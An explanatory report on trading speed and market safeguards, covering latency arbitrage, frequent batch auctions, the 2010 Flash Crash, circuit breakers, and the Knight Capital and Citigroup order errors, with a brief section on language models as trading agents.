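Such software still loses most races. London participants outside the top six tried to cancel a quote at stake in a race only about 8% of the time, compared with 35% for the top six. Aquilina and colleagues guess that the slower firms usually learn a quote is stale only after someone has taken it. Measured against the price ten seconds later, these participants lost 1.9 basis points on quotes taken in races and earned 0.15 on their other quotes. Overall they lost about 0.3 basis points, or £30 per £1 million, which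 an investor who wanted to trade anyway can bear.

Individual investors are slower still. On the Shenzhen exchange, they mainly watch prices that refresh every three seconds, according to *Tracking High-Frequency Trading Activity in China and Its Effects on Market Quality* (2026), while the fast firms depend on data about every order.

The cost can be higher on private venues called dark pools, which hide their orders and often copy their prices from public exchanges. If the copied price is out of date, the trade happens at the wrong price. *Engineered Simultaneity* (2026) cites research which found that high-frequency traders were on the profitable side of 96% to 99% of dark-pool trades at stale prices. A fund that delegates its trading should therefore consider where its broker sends the orders.

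### Frequent batch auctions

Budish and colleagues proposed frequent batch auctions, in which the exchange collects orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then executes them together at a single price.

Suppose an exchange holds an auction every 100 milliseconds, and a market maker is offering a share at £10.00 when public news raises its value to £10.05. If the news arrives in the middle of the interval, the market maker has tens of milliseconds to cancel, and a sniper who is 100 microseconds faster gains nothing. That lead helps only if the news arrives in the last 100 microseconds before the auction, which is one-thousandth of the interval.

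Even then, the sniper has to compete on price. Several firms will have seen the news in time to bid, and a firm that bids £10.01 loses to one that bids £10.02. They bid each other up to about £10.05, so the market maker sells at close to the right price. If the exchange processed orders one at a time, the first buyer would pay only £10.00.

Batch auctions would end the race but would not bring back the human approver. The tenth of a second between auctions is less than half the average person's reaction time, and firms would still need computers to quote prices in hundreds of thousands of auctions a day. A payment hold also imposes a delay, but it can last long enough for someone at the bank to investigate.

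### What happened when exchanges used batches

The best natural experiment comes from Taiwan, whose stock exchange used batch auctions for years. Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, reviews two studies of it. Twu and Wang (2018) studied the period from 2010 to 2014, when the exchange shortened the interval between auctions from 25 seconds to 5. Measures of how accurately prices reflected information gave mixed results, but overall market quality improved. Lee and colleagues (2026) studied the switch to continuous trading in 2020. Liquidity and price accuracy improved for small and medium-sized companies, while price accuracy barely changed for large ones. Faster traders captured more of the gains, and individual investors in smaller companies lost more.

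These results are evidence against slow batches, but less clearly against fast ones. Five seconds is 50 times as long as the tenth of a second that Budish and colleagues suggested, and waiting for a price should do much less harm over a shorter interval. But the losses of individual investors after the switch are what one would expect if continuous trading rewards speed.

Several European exchanges run periodic auctions alongside continuous trading. According to Aldridge, the European Securities and Markets Authority found that traders had tied 99.9% of the orders in these auctions to prices set elsewhere, and that about 80% of orders traded at the midpoint of the continuous market's spread. These auctions therefore provide little evidence about the proposal, because traders were still racing to set the price in the continuous market.

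Aldridge thinks that generally replacing continuous trading with batch auctions would swap one drawback for another. No transaction price can form between auctions, so news takes longer to show up in prices. In a simulation based on Aldridge's model of traders who dislike waiting, dark pools did best and batch auctions worst, with a continuous public exchange in between. The ranking depends on how much traders mind the wait. With an interval of a tenth of a second, the average wait is a twentieth of a second, which could matter to a firm hedging a position in Chicago but not to a pension fund.

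### Speed bumps

A speed bump keeps trading continuous but delays incoming messages. A *symmetric* bump delays all of them equally. The American exchange IEX, for example, delays incoming orders by 350 microseconds. This doesn't protect an ordinary quote, because the sniper's order and the owner's cancellation still arrive in the same sequence. The delay helps with orders that the exchange itself reprices, such as those that follow the midpoint of the wider market, because the exchange can update their price while the sniper's order is still waiting.

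An *asymmetric* bump delays orders that would take a quote but lets cancellations through at once. If the delay is longer than the fastest sniper's lead, the owner of a stale quote can withdraw it in time. The objection is that owners could use the same delay to withdraw good quotes. If an investor sends orders to buy the same share on several exchanges and the first purchase goes through, a market maker on an exchange with an asymmetric bump can see that purchase and cancel its own quote before the investor's order reaches it. Investors would then see quotes they couldn't reliably trade against.

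Between 2015 and 2019, IEX, the Chicago Stock Exchange, Cboe EDGA, ICE Futures and the London Metal Exchange filed proposals for delays. Aquilina and colleagues, who list these proposals, say regulators around the world had not broadly agreed on what to do about latency arbitrage.

### Why exchanges might keep the race

*A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation* (Budish, Lee and Shim, 2019) argues that exchanges' incentive to end the race may be too weak, even though an exchange that ended it should attract customers if doing so would save investors 17% of the cost of liquidity. Exchanges compete hard on trading fees and earn little from them. They profit from data and speed, according to the summary of Budish's account in a16z crypto's *High-frequency trading and the design of financial markets*, including by selling fast data feeds and renting out space next to the matching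 engine. Firms pay high prices for both because they are racing.

An exchange that introduced batch auctions could win business from its rivals at first. But if the rivals copied the design, every exchange would lose much of its income from selling fast access, and none would keep an advantage. An established exchange therefore does better if nobody starts, and a newcomer may not recover its development costs before others copy it. A regulator could require batch auctions, or could help the first exchange to adopt them, for instance by making rivals wait before copying it.

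### The case for fast trading

Defenders of high-frequency trading point out that investors pay much less to trade than they did when people set the prices. Among the studies that Aldridge reviews, Hendershott and colleagues (2011) found that algorithmic trading narrowed spreads and made quotes more informative. Brogaard and colleagues (2014) found that high-frequency traders tended to trade in the direction of lasting price changes and against temporary errors, which makes prices more accurate. A market maker that can update its quotes quickly also needs less protection against trading at a stale price, so it can offer a narrower spread. The main counterexample is the Flash Crash of May 2010. According to a study that Aldridge cites, high-frequency traders made the fall worse, though they did not start it.

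Most of this evidence compares computers with people or with slower computers. It doesn't show that investors gain when the fastest firm cuts its reaction time from ten microseconds to five. Aquilina and colleagues note that the largest falls in trading costs seem to have come between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, before firms measured the race in microseconds. Trading would still be computerised under frequent batch auctions, so most of those savings should remain.

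Still, a firm can't easily separate useful speed from wasteful speed. The same equipment lets a market maker cancel its own stale quotes and snipe other firms', and two of London's top six firms did a lot of both. A tax on speed or a ban on fast trading would hurt market making too. The argument for changing the auction is that it makes a tiny speed advantage less valuable without banning fast trading.

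### Language models as traders

Language models are much too slow for these races. In Kang and colleagues' trading simulation, the fastest profitable model took 623 milliseconds to respond, more than 60,000 times the usual winning margin in London. To compete, a model would have to run tens of thousands of times faster, and it would still have more to compute than the simple programs and special-purpose chips that now win.

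Researchers mostly use language models for other work. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) surveys 185 studies published up to September 2026. The systems in these studies look for signals that predict prices, divide money among investments and manage risk, and some give several models different roles, as an investment firm does with its staff. The survey lists latency among the main obstacles, along with errors that spread from one step to the next and strategies that stop working. A fund that reconsiders its holdings once a day can wait a minute for a model's answer, but a market maker can't.

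A slow model can still influence fast trading if it does its work beforehand. AlphaAgent, one system in the survey, searches for trading signals and writes them as code. An ordinary program can then run that code without calling the model again, much as Jev followed the slower model's instructions in Pan and colleagues' games. The firm has time to test the code and have a person approve it before risking any money.

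It is unclear how well these systems would do with real money. Only 80 of the 185 studies had a model produce trades and tested the results in historical data, a simulation or a live market. Of those, only 47 stated their assumptions about transaction costs and 50 reported separating their data by time so that a system could not learn from future data. Ignoring costs or learning from future data can make a losing strategy look profitable.

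If language models replace people in finance, they will probably do so first in research and in choosing investments, where speed gives little reason to remove the approver. A fund whose model proposes buying £10 million of shares could have an analyst review the proposal for an hour. At £100 an hour, the review would cost a tenth of a basis point of the trade, less than the fund already loses to sniping.

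## The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 and automatic trading halts

On 6 May 2010, American stock index futures fell by more than 5% in under five minutes, pulling share prices down, and recovered most of the loss within half an hour. People made several of the decisions that led to this episode, known as the Flash Crash, although it is the usual example of what can go wrong when computers trade without waiting for human approval.

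The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, published that September by the staffs of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees American futures markets, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees American share markets. In *The Flash Crash* (2017), Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues studied the trading records of the futures market where the fall began.

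### The afternoon, minute by minute

The market was already nervous about European government debt. *Crash Cart*, a statement by CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010), said that sellers were struggling to find buyers by mid-afternoon. The joint report gives figures for the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 that trades only on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange. Standing offers to buy it had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the morning to $2.65 billion by 2:30 p.m. New York time.

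At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund group began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shares against a fall. The regulators did not name the group, but the press identified it as Waddell & Reed. The group used a computer program that was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how quickly the order was filled. The sale was the largest one-day change in any trader's position since the start of the year.

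High-frequency traders bought some of the contracts, and investors who wanted to hold them bought others. Arbitrageurs also bought contracts and sold shares in the index, or SPY, a fund that holds those shares. Their trades spread the selling from the Chicago futures market to the stock market.

Between 2:41 and 2:44, the fast traders began to sell what they had bought, and the futures and SPY each fell by about 3%. The selling also raised the trading volume, so the fund group's program sold faster.

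From 2:45:13 to 2:45:27, the fast traders mostly traded with each other. They traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the total, but bought only about 200 more than they sold, according to the report passage quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Under the 9% rule, that volume alone required the program to sell another 2,430 contracts, about twelve times the fast traders' net purchases. The program used volume as a sign that buyers were plentiful, which was wrong in this case.

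By 2:45:28, offers to buy had fallen to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the morning's level. The exchange's computers then stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. This mechanism, called Stop Logic, guards against chains of stop orders, which are instructions to sell once the price falls to a set level. One such sale can push the price low enough to set off the next. Stop Logic pauses trading if a chain would move the E-mini by more than six index points, which was about half a per cent at the time. Traders can enter, change and cancel orders during the pause, but no trades execute until an auction sets a new price.

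Trading resumed at 2:45:33, and the price steadied and began to rise. The selling program kept selling into the rising market until about 2:51. By 3:08 the E-mini was almost back where it had started.

Many individual shares and funds kept falling after the futures had begun to recover. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels, some at a penny or less and others at $100,000. The most extreme prices came from *stub quotes*, offers to buy or sell that market makers had placed far from the market price to satisfy a rule that they must always quote. Nobody expected to trade at them, but once the realistic quotes had gone, an investor's order to sell at any price could be filled at one cent.

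These trades were a small part of the afternoon's business. Preliminary slides from SEC staff (SEC, 2010) show about 5 million trades at a loss between 2:40 and 3:00, 98% of them down by less than 10%. Another 11,510 trades were down by more than 90%, at an average price of about 16 cents a share. The main indices ended the day about 3% down.

### Cancelling the worst trades

That evening, the exchanges agreed to cancel trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 at prices 60% or more away from the last trade at or before 2:40. The SEC's chairman, Mary Schapiro, told Congress five days later that the cancellations covered 286 securities, a number that rose to 326 in the final report.

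If a share had last traded at $40, the exchanges cancelled a sale at $15 but let a sale at $17 stand, so the investor who sold at $17 lost $23 a share. The rule also hurt some buyers. If a firm bought a share at $15 and sold it at $38 a few minutes later, the exchanges cancelled only the purchase, so the firm had sold a share it didn't own and had to buy another to deliver.

Firms told the regulators that they were less willing to buy because they did not know which trades the exchanges would cancel. A fall of this kind ends when someone buys at a low price, but a sensible buyer waits if exchanges may later cancel the best purchases and leave the bad ones. Later in 2010, the exchanges therefore set their cancellation thresholds in advance. In events affecting more than 20 securities, for instance, they would cancel trades at least 30% away from the reference price.

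### What the fast traders did

Kirilenko and colleagues had the CFTC's record of every E-mini transaction from 3 to 6 May, with a code for each of more than 15,000 accounts. They identified intermediaries as accounts that bought and sold all day without building up large holdings. They called the 16 most active High Frequency Traders and the other intermediaries Market Makers. They classified the accounts using data from the three days before the crash, so an account's behaviour on 6 May could not change its group.

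On those three days, the fast traders took part in about 34% of the volume. On 6 May their share was 29%, but total volume more than doubled, so they traded more than usual.

The main test asks how a group's holdings moved with the price. For each second *t*, it fits the equation

change in holdings(t) = a + b × change in holdings(t − 1) + c × holdings(t − 1) + Σ βᵢ × price change(t − i) + error

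where the sum runs from the current second back to 20 seconds earlier. A negative *c* means that the group tends to sell when it holds a lot and buy when it holds little. A positive β for the current second means that it buys while the price is rising. Kirilenko and colleagues then checked whether these numbers were different during the fall.

As prices fell, only one of the fast traders' price coefficients changed significantly, and there was little evidence in a joint test that their overall trading pattern had changed. The Market Makers' trading pattern did change. On ordinary days, the Market Makers bought as the price dropped, as textbook market makers do, while the fast traders sold.

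The fast traders were also good at trading just before the price moved, which fits latency arbitrage. Over the three earlier days, they made about 58% of the purchases that took up the last 100 contracts before the best selling price rose, but only 15% of the purchases in the first 100 contracts afterwards.

The fast traders did not start the crash, and they were far too small to absorb the selling. Their combined holdings did not exceed about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days. During the fall, investors reducing their positions sold about 34,000 more contracts than investors building positions bought. Other traders, many of them probably arbitrageurs between futures and shares, bought most of the difference.

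Fast traders can worsen a crash without changing their behaviour. A firm that normally sells its holdings within minutes will also do so in a falling market, and the fast traders sold about 2,000 contracts shortly before the pause, as prices fell further. Kirilenko and colleagues said outright in a 2011 draft that the fast traders' responses had made the crash worse, and in a 2014 draft that fast traders had contributed by demanding to trade ahead of everyone else. The published paper is more cautious and makes no causal claim from the regressions. Aldridge cites it as evidence that fast traders amplified the fall, which is closer to the drafts.

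The data also include only completed trades, not orders that traders withdrew, so a firm could have cancelled many of its offers to buy without the test detecting it.

### Rival explanations

In April 2015, American authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London, with *spoofing*, or placing orders he meant to cancel so that others would see more selling than there was. The CFTC alleged in its complaint that his orders made up 20% to 29% of all offers to sell E-minis for more than two hours on 6 May. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to spoofing and wire fraud.

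Those orders were large enough that he plausibly helped to push the price down and frighten off buyers. But his plea doesn't establish that he caused the crash, and at most he made an already fragile market somewhat worse. He had switched off the program that placed the orders by about 2:41, before the steepest part of the fall, and he used similar tactics on many other days without a similar crash.

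Another explanation is that trading was divided among many venues. Futures and shares in the same companies stay in line only because arbitrageurs trade between them. Menkveld and Yueshen, in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, used the large seller's own trades to argue that this link may have broken during the crash, which would have cut Chicago off from buyers elsewhere. In support of this explanation, Madhavan (2012) found that the funds that traded at stub-quote prices tended to be those whose trading was spread over the most venues. But fragmentation can't explain why the E-mini started to fall, since it trades on only one venue.

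The evidence is strongest for a withdrawal of liquidity. Offers to buy E-minis had more than halved before the large sale began and almost vanished by 2:45. Several researchers also found that the balance of buying and selling had shown signs of trouble hours earlier. This explanation is compatible with the others, because a sale that a deep market could absorb may overwhelm a thin one. It also explains how the same fund group had made a sale as large within the previous year without causing a crash.

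Some disputes remain about the sale. Nanex, a data company, argued that the seller only placed offers and waited for buyers, but Menkveld and Yueshen found that about half of its orders were market orders, which trade at the best price available. Chilton said there was "no one culprit", and nothing published since has overturned that view.

### Would a human approver have helped?

A person couldn't have approved each of the fund group's trades. If they averaged five contracts, like the market's trades that day, the group made 15,000 trades in about 20 minutes, or more than 12 a second.

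A person did not need to approve every trade, however. The decision that mattered was the choice of program and settings, which someone at the fund group made. In its earlier sale of the same size, the group had combined manual trading with programs that considered price and time as well as volume, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. On 6 May it used a program that considered only volume. A rule to stop selling if the price fell 2% would have been easy to add and would have halted the program before the worst of the fall.

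A supervisor could also have helped. Nine minutes passed between the start of the sale and the sharp fall at 2:41, long enough for someone to notice that the program was selling at several times the earlier pace. Stopping would have left the group exposed to a fall in its shares, and a 1% drop on $4.1 billion while it waited would have cost $41 million. But prices could also have risen, and the group had accepted hours of such risk before. Selling so fast also cost the group about $19 million for every 1% by which it lowered the price of the 35,000 contracts sold by 2:45.

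Staff at firms that traded shares did have time to intervene, and their decisions made matters worse. Many firms had programmed their systems to pause after a large price move so that staff could look at the market before trading again. The joint report found that some of these firms then widened their spreads and many withdrew altogether. Others switched to trading by hand but had to limit themselves to a few securities because volume had risen almost tenfold.

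Each firm had good reason to stop trading, because its staff couldn't tell whether the prices were real, whether their data were wrong, or which trades the exchanges would cancel. A market maker that stops trading protects itself but leaves other investors with one fewer buyer. When all the human approvers pause at once, investors' orders execute against the stub quotes.

Aldridge and Krawciw (2026) conclude in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* that automated systems can each work as designed while their combined effect destabilises the market. Another weakness of review within a single firm is that it can miss this danger. An approver who saw a fast trader's request to sell a few hundred contracts, and knew that the firm always reduced its holdings this way, would have had no reason to refuse.

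The exchange's pause applied to the whole futures market at once. It lasted five seconds, about 22 times the average reaction time in Woods and colleagues' experiment. That was long enough for people to notice that trading had stopped but far too short to work out why. The pause probably helped because buyers had time to send orders before the next sale, and the auction matched them all at one price, like a single round of a frequent batch auction. People at the exchange had chosen the trigger and the length of the pause beforehand, so this was policy-level control.

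The timing is strong evidence that the pause ended the fall, because the price began to recover when trading resumed, while the large sale was still going on. One crash cannot prove this, since buyers might have returned anyway. Share trading had no pause that applied across all exchanges. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some shares, but orders could go to other exchanges, where the remaining offers were often worse.

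### Price bands and circuit breakers

The United States already had circuit breakers for the whole stock market, introduced after the crash of October 1987. They halted trading only if the Dow Jones index fell by at least 10%, and on 6 May it was down about 9% at its lowest point. Even a 10% fall would not have stopped trading, because that threshold no longer applied after 2:30 p.m.

Regulators first added five-minute pauses for individual shares and banned stub quotes. In 2013 they began to replace the pauses with a system called *limit up-limit down*, which blocks extreme trades before they happen.

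The system sets a band around each share's average price over the previous five minutes. For shares above $3, the band normally extends 5% either way for large companies and 10% for most others. If a large company's share has averaged $50, nobody can buy or sell it below $47.50 or above $52.50. The band moves with the average, so a price can still fall a long way, but only in steps.

Suppose selling pushes the lowest offer down to $47.50. Traders then have 15 seconds to buy or withdraw every share offered at that price. Otherwise, the share's main exchange declares a five-minute pause that applies on every exchange, then reopens trading with an auction. The 15 seconds are useful mainly to computers, but five minutes is enough for a person to check the news about one company and decide whether to bid.

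The market-wide circuit breakers, also revised in 2013, are now triggered by falls in the S&P 500. A fall of 7% from the previous day's close stops all share trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 13% stops it for another 15 minutes. Neither halt applies after 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20% at any time closes the market for the rest of the day.

### The halts under stress

On 24 August 2015, after heavy falls in China, the S&P 500 dropped by about 5% at the opening. The drop was too small to halt the whole market, but the price bands triggered 1,278 pauses in 471 securities, most of them exchange-traded funds. Many shares opened late on the New York Stock Exchange, where floor traders opened the most volatile ones by hand. Without prices for those shares, market makers couldn't tell what the funds that held them were worth. Some funds fell by 30% or more, although their holdings had lost far less.

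The pauses sometimes prolonged the confusion. A fund could reopen at a distorted price, which then became the centre of its new band. When buyers tried to correct the price, the fund could hit the edge of the band again. Five minutes is a reasonable time to examine one security, but not dozens at once. Regulators later changed the reopening rules so that a pause continues until the main exchange's auction produces a price within limits that gradually widen.

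The breakers for the whole market had their first real test in March 2020, as the coronavirus spread. The 7% threshold stopped trading four times:

| Date in March 2020 | Trading stopped at | S&P 500 at the close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m. | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | −5.2% |

Trading resumed in an orderly way each time, and the index never fell by 13%. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded in 2021 that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm, but its members had helped to run the system they were judging, and nobody can observe the same days without halts. On three of the four days the index closed below the level that had triggered the halt. This wasn't a failure of the rule, because investors in 2020 had good reason to think that companies were worth less. In 2010 the price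 had fallen because there were too few buyers, and a short pause could bring them back.

Badly chosen thresholds can speed up a fall in prices. Traders who expect a halt may rush to sell while they still can, which economists call the magnet effect. In January 2016 China introduced circuit breakers that stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. On 7 January prices fell through both thresholds, and the market closed within half an hour of opening. The authorities suspended the rule after four days of trading. The American thresholds for the first and second halts, 7% and 13%, are much further apart.

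An automatic limit also depends on the software that calculates it. On 3 June 2024, a fault in the system that publishes the price bands produced incorrect bands for about 40 shares. Berkshire Hathaway's most expensive shares, which had closed above $600,000, appeared to trade at about $185. The New York Stock Exchange paused trading, and its staff had to cancel the mistaken trades that the bands should have prevented.

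In April 2025, new American tariffs caused the sharpest stock market falls since 2020. The S&P 500 lost 4.8% on 3 April and 6.0% on 4 April, but neither fall reached the 7% that triggers a market-wide halt. On 7 April, the index swung from a loss of more than 4% to a gain of more than 3% within the first hour of trading, after a false report that the president was considering a 90-day pause in the tariffs. The White House denied the report and the gains disappeared. The market-wide circuit breakers could not halt the rise because they respond only to falls. Traders who stopped to check the report missed the rise but avoided buying at the top.

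## Knight Capital's 45 minutes and the controls on one firm's orders

Market-wide halts can slow a general fall in prices, but they do little to protect a firm whose own computers are sending mistaken orders. On 1 August 2012, a software fault at the broker Knight Capital cost the firm more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Knight accounted for roughly a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. The fullest account is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

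### The code left in the router

Knight used a program called SMARS to divide each customer's order into smaller "child orders" and send these to exchanges and other venues. SMARS had to stop sending them once the customer had all the shares ordered, which required a count of the shares already bought.

Power Peg, an old feature of SMARS, used a counter to stop sending child orders once the customer's order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. With the counter moved, Power Peg would keep sending child orders even after the customer's order was filled.

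The New York Stock Exchange planned to start a new trading scheme for individual investors' orders on 1 August 2012. For this scheme, Knight wrote code to replace Power Peg. It also reused the flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once switched Power Peg on. A "yes" would start the new function on a server with the new code, but it would start Power Peg on a server that still had the old code.

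Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time, starting on 27 July. A technician missed one of the eight servers. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required anyone to.

### The morning of 1 August

At about 8:01 a.m., while SMARS was processing orders for pre-market trading, another Knight system began emailing staff about an error labelled "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, staff generally did not read such messages, and nobody acted on them.

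After the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg and sent child orders without stopping. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete but did not pass this information to SMARS.

Power Peg processed only 212 customer orders, but SMARS turned them into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering more than 397 million shares. That is nearly 1,500 trades a second, or about 19,000 for each customer order. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies. In the other 74, it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares that it did not own and would have to buy back.

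Knight's own trades also moved prices against it. In 37 of the stocks, its trades made up more than half of the volume, and the price moved by more than 10%. A firm that pushes a price up by buying usually sells the shares for less than it paid. The total loss averages roughly $10 million per minute of the fault, although some of it probably arose later, when Knight closed the positions.

Knight's technology staff looked for the fault while SMARS continued to trade. In one attempt to fix it, they undid the latest change, a common first response to a software fault, by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Incoming orders still carried the flag, and with only the old code left to respond to it, those servers started running Power Peg too.

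### How much did speed explain?

Competition on speed explains why nobody at Knight approved each child order. Staff could not have reviewed 1,500 trades a second, and customers would not have wanted to wait. But competition explains much less about the failures that let the fault occur and continue.

The missed server had nothing to do with trading speed. Knight spread the installation over several days, and a second technician could perhaps have checked all eight servers in an hour. If that hour cost $100, the check would break even if it prevented a loss of this size once in 4.6 million installations. There was easily time for it before the scheme's starting date, though a broker that was not ready by then might have lost business to its rivals. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check could have prevented the episode.

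Knight also had no automatic limit on its total exposure. It used a holding account for trades it could not match to a customer's order. The account had a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to anything that could stop new orders. If the unwanted positions had grown at an even pace, they would have passed $2 million in less than a second.

Speed could give a firm some reason to avoid such a limit. Checking an order before it leaves takes a little time, and the winners of London's races were often only 5 to 10 microseconds ahead. But a firm can run the check alongside its trading without delaying any order, by adding up completed trades and cutting off the router when the total is too high. If that check had run one second late, it would have cost Knight about $170,000 at the average rate of loss.

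The third failure was in supervision. Senior staff saw large positions building up in the holding account when the market opened, but could not quickly tell where they came from because the account held several kinds of trade. Their monitoring screen did not display the limits or raise automatic alerts, and it lagged during heavy trading.

The speed of the trading made this failure much more expensive, since every minute of investigation cost about $10 million. But Knight's staff could have disconnected SMARS first and investigated the fault afterwards. Suppose an unnecessary shutdown would have cost Knight $1 million in lost business, and finding the fault would take ten minutes. Disconnecting first would then be the better choice if there was more than a 1% chance that the fault was real. Knight had no procedure for when its technology staff should disconnect SMARS.

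The most likely explanation for the failures is that nobody had thought carefully about how SMARS might fail. It is hard to blame them on indifference to other people's losses, because Knight itself lost an enormous amount and a second technician would have cost it almost nothing.

### The American market access rule

The SEC already required firms to consider this under Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, which it adopted in November 2010. The rule's main requirements applied from July 2011. It covers brokers that send orders directly to exchanges, whether for customers or for themselves.

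The rule requires brokers to have controls that block any order that would take a customer or the firm past a preset credit or capital limit. Suppose Knight had set a firm-wide limit of $200 million on unwanted positions. If its positions and losses had both grown at an even pace, it would have reached the limit in about 80 seconds and lost about $14 million.

A broker must also block orders that appear to be mistakes because of their price or size, or because they duplicate earlier orders. A limit on the size of individual orders would have missed Knight's fault, since the average trade was for only about 100 shares. A check for duplicates could have caught it almost immediately by comparing the shares leaving SMARS with the shares customers had ordered.

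Knight had a price control that stopped SMARS from trading more than 9.5% away from the market price at the time the customer's order arrived. But it did not apply to orders that arrived before the market opened and were meant for the exchange's opening auction, as the 212 orders were. Even where it applied, it would have allowed any number of unwanted trades within 9.5% of that price.

The rule also requires written procedures, regular reviews and an annual certificate from the chief executive. These requirements did not help much at Knight. In 2011, its staff reviewed the firm's controls and concluded that they complied with the rule. But the staff mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that these worked as intended. They did not consider what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned.

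A few months later, in October 2011, one of Knight's trading desks accidentally used test data to produce live quotes, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight corrected the system involved but did not ask whether its other systems could send mistaken orders. In March 2012, because of a drafting error, the chief executive certified only that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule. After the August loss, Knight paid $12 million to settle the first case under the rule, as the SEC (2013) announced.

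### The European controls

The European Union has more detailed requirements in technical standards called RTS 6, and Britain applies its own version. The standards require five kinds of control before an order reaches the market: limits on the order's price, its value, its number of shares, the number of messages a firm sends, and how often an algorithm repeats a trade.

The limit on repetition fits the Knight case best. When an algorithm has repeated its action a preset number of times, the system must switch off until a designated employee turns it on again. If Knight had set the limit at 10,000 trades, SMARS would have stopped after about seven seconds. This control brings back a human approver without delaying each trade, because the employee only has to decide whether the system should continue.

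Firms must test their algorithms before using them and after any important change. A test in 2005 would probably have shown that Power Peg no longer stopped. Tests of the new code in 2012 would not have found the missed server, because the code itself worked. Knight could have found it only by checking the installation or sending a small trial order through every server.

Firms must also test whether their systems can handle twice the highest volume of messages and trades in the previous six months. Such a test might have shown that Knight's monitoring screen fell behind when trading was heavy.

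RTS 6 also requires a kill switch that can cancel all of a firm's unfilled orders at once. To work at Knight, it would also have had to stop SMARS from sending new ones. Assuming the unwanted trades came at an even pace, using the switch five minutes after the opening would have prevented almost 90% of them but still left Knight with about $740 million of positions to dispose of. Someone would also have had to be willing to shut down a router that handled at least 1% of American share trading.

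Finally, firms must monitor their trading in real time. The 97 emails show that alerts alone are not enough. A firm also has to decide who will read the alerts and what that person may switch off.

A firm cannot avoid the rules for algorithmic trading by having a trader approve the computer's orders. The European Securities and Markets Authority's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) notes that some firms require a trader to authorise orders before they are sent. The rules still apply if an algorithm chose the price, quantity or timing. This seems sensible, because an approver can make mistakes too, as happened at Citigroup in 2022.

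### Citigroup's $444 billion order

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London trading business meant to sell $58 million of European shares but entered an order to sell $444 billion. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority, the arm of the Bank of England that supervises large banks and investment firms, both investigated, and each published its findings in a *Final Notice* (2024).

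The trader was hedging a client's trade by selling a basket of shares that matched a European index. The tool for building such baskets was unavailable, so the trader entered the order by hand. The software had separate fields for the value in dollars and the number of units of the index. The trader typed 58 million into the units field, and each unit was worth about $7,684.

The trader then checked a field that normally displayed the order's total value. That field relied on an outside price feed that was not working, and the software had replaced the missing price with −1, so the field displayed −58,000,000, which looked like the intended sale. Other fields on the same screen displayed the correct total, but the trader did not check them.

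Next, a window appeared with 711 warnings, only 18 of which were visible without scrolling. Some were *hard blocks*, which a trader cannot override, and the rest were *soft blocks*, which a trader can dismiss. The trader dismissed all the soft blocks at once without reading the whole list. A final window gave the value of the remaining orders as about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

| What happened to the order | Value |
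|---|---|
| The trader entered it | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks on single shares stopped part of it | $248 billion |
| The trading system rejected part of it, because of missing data and closed markets | $7 billion |
| The trading system suspended part of it after selling began | $163 billion |
| Citigroup sold part of it before the trader cancelled the rest | $1.4 billion |

The selling algorithm was set to spread the order over the rest of the day. The trader cancelled about 14 minutes after selling began, when only a small part had been sold. Even so, within five minutes an index of European shares outside Britain fell to just over 4% below its previous close. The regulators say only that the fall coincided with the sale. Citigroup lost $48 million, and the two regulators fined it £27.8 million and £33.9 million, according to the FCA (2024). The larger fine was the Prudential Regulation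 Authority's first under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised it.

### What the human checks missed

Citigroup's trader missed three chances to notice the error. Each time, the trader was checking their own order and expected to see 58 million. Serious warnings were also harder to spot because they were mixed with hundreds of others. The most useful soft block should have warned that the basket was worth more than $100 million. It was at the bottom of the list, and because of the missing price data, it showed only that the software could not find the total value.

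The algorithm was going to sell all day, so a colleague had time to review the order first. If European shares had moved by 0.1% during a ten-minute review, the delay would have cost or saved Citigroup $58,000 on the intended sale. Citigroup could also have limited this review to baskets above $100 million, or to those whose value the software could not calculate.

The staff who were supposed to supervise the trading also failed. The team that normally watched these orders was on leave, and the desk covering for it received 284 alerts within six seconds but did not pass them on. As prices fell, the desk's staff called other trading desks and searched the news for the cause, unaware that their own firm was selling. A second monitoring team's system filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. The team emailed about the problem 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order,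 and followed up four hours later.

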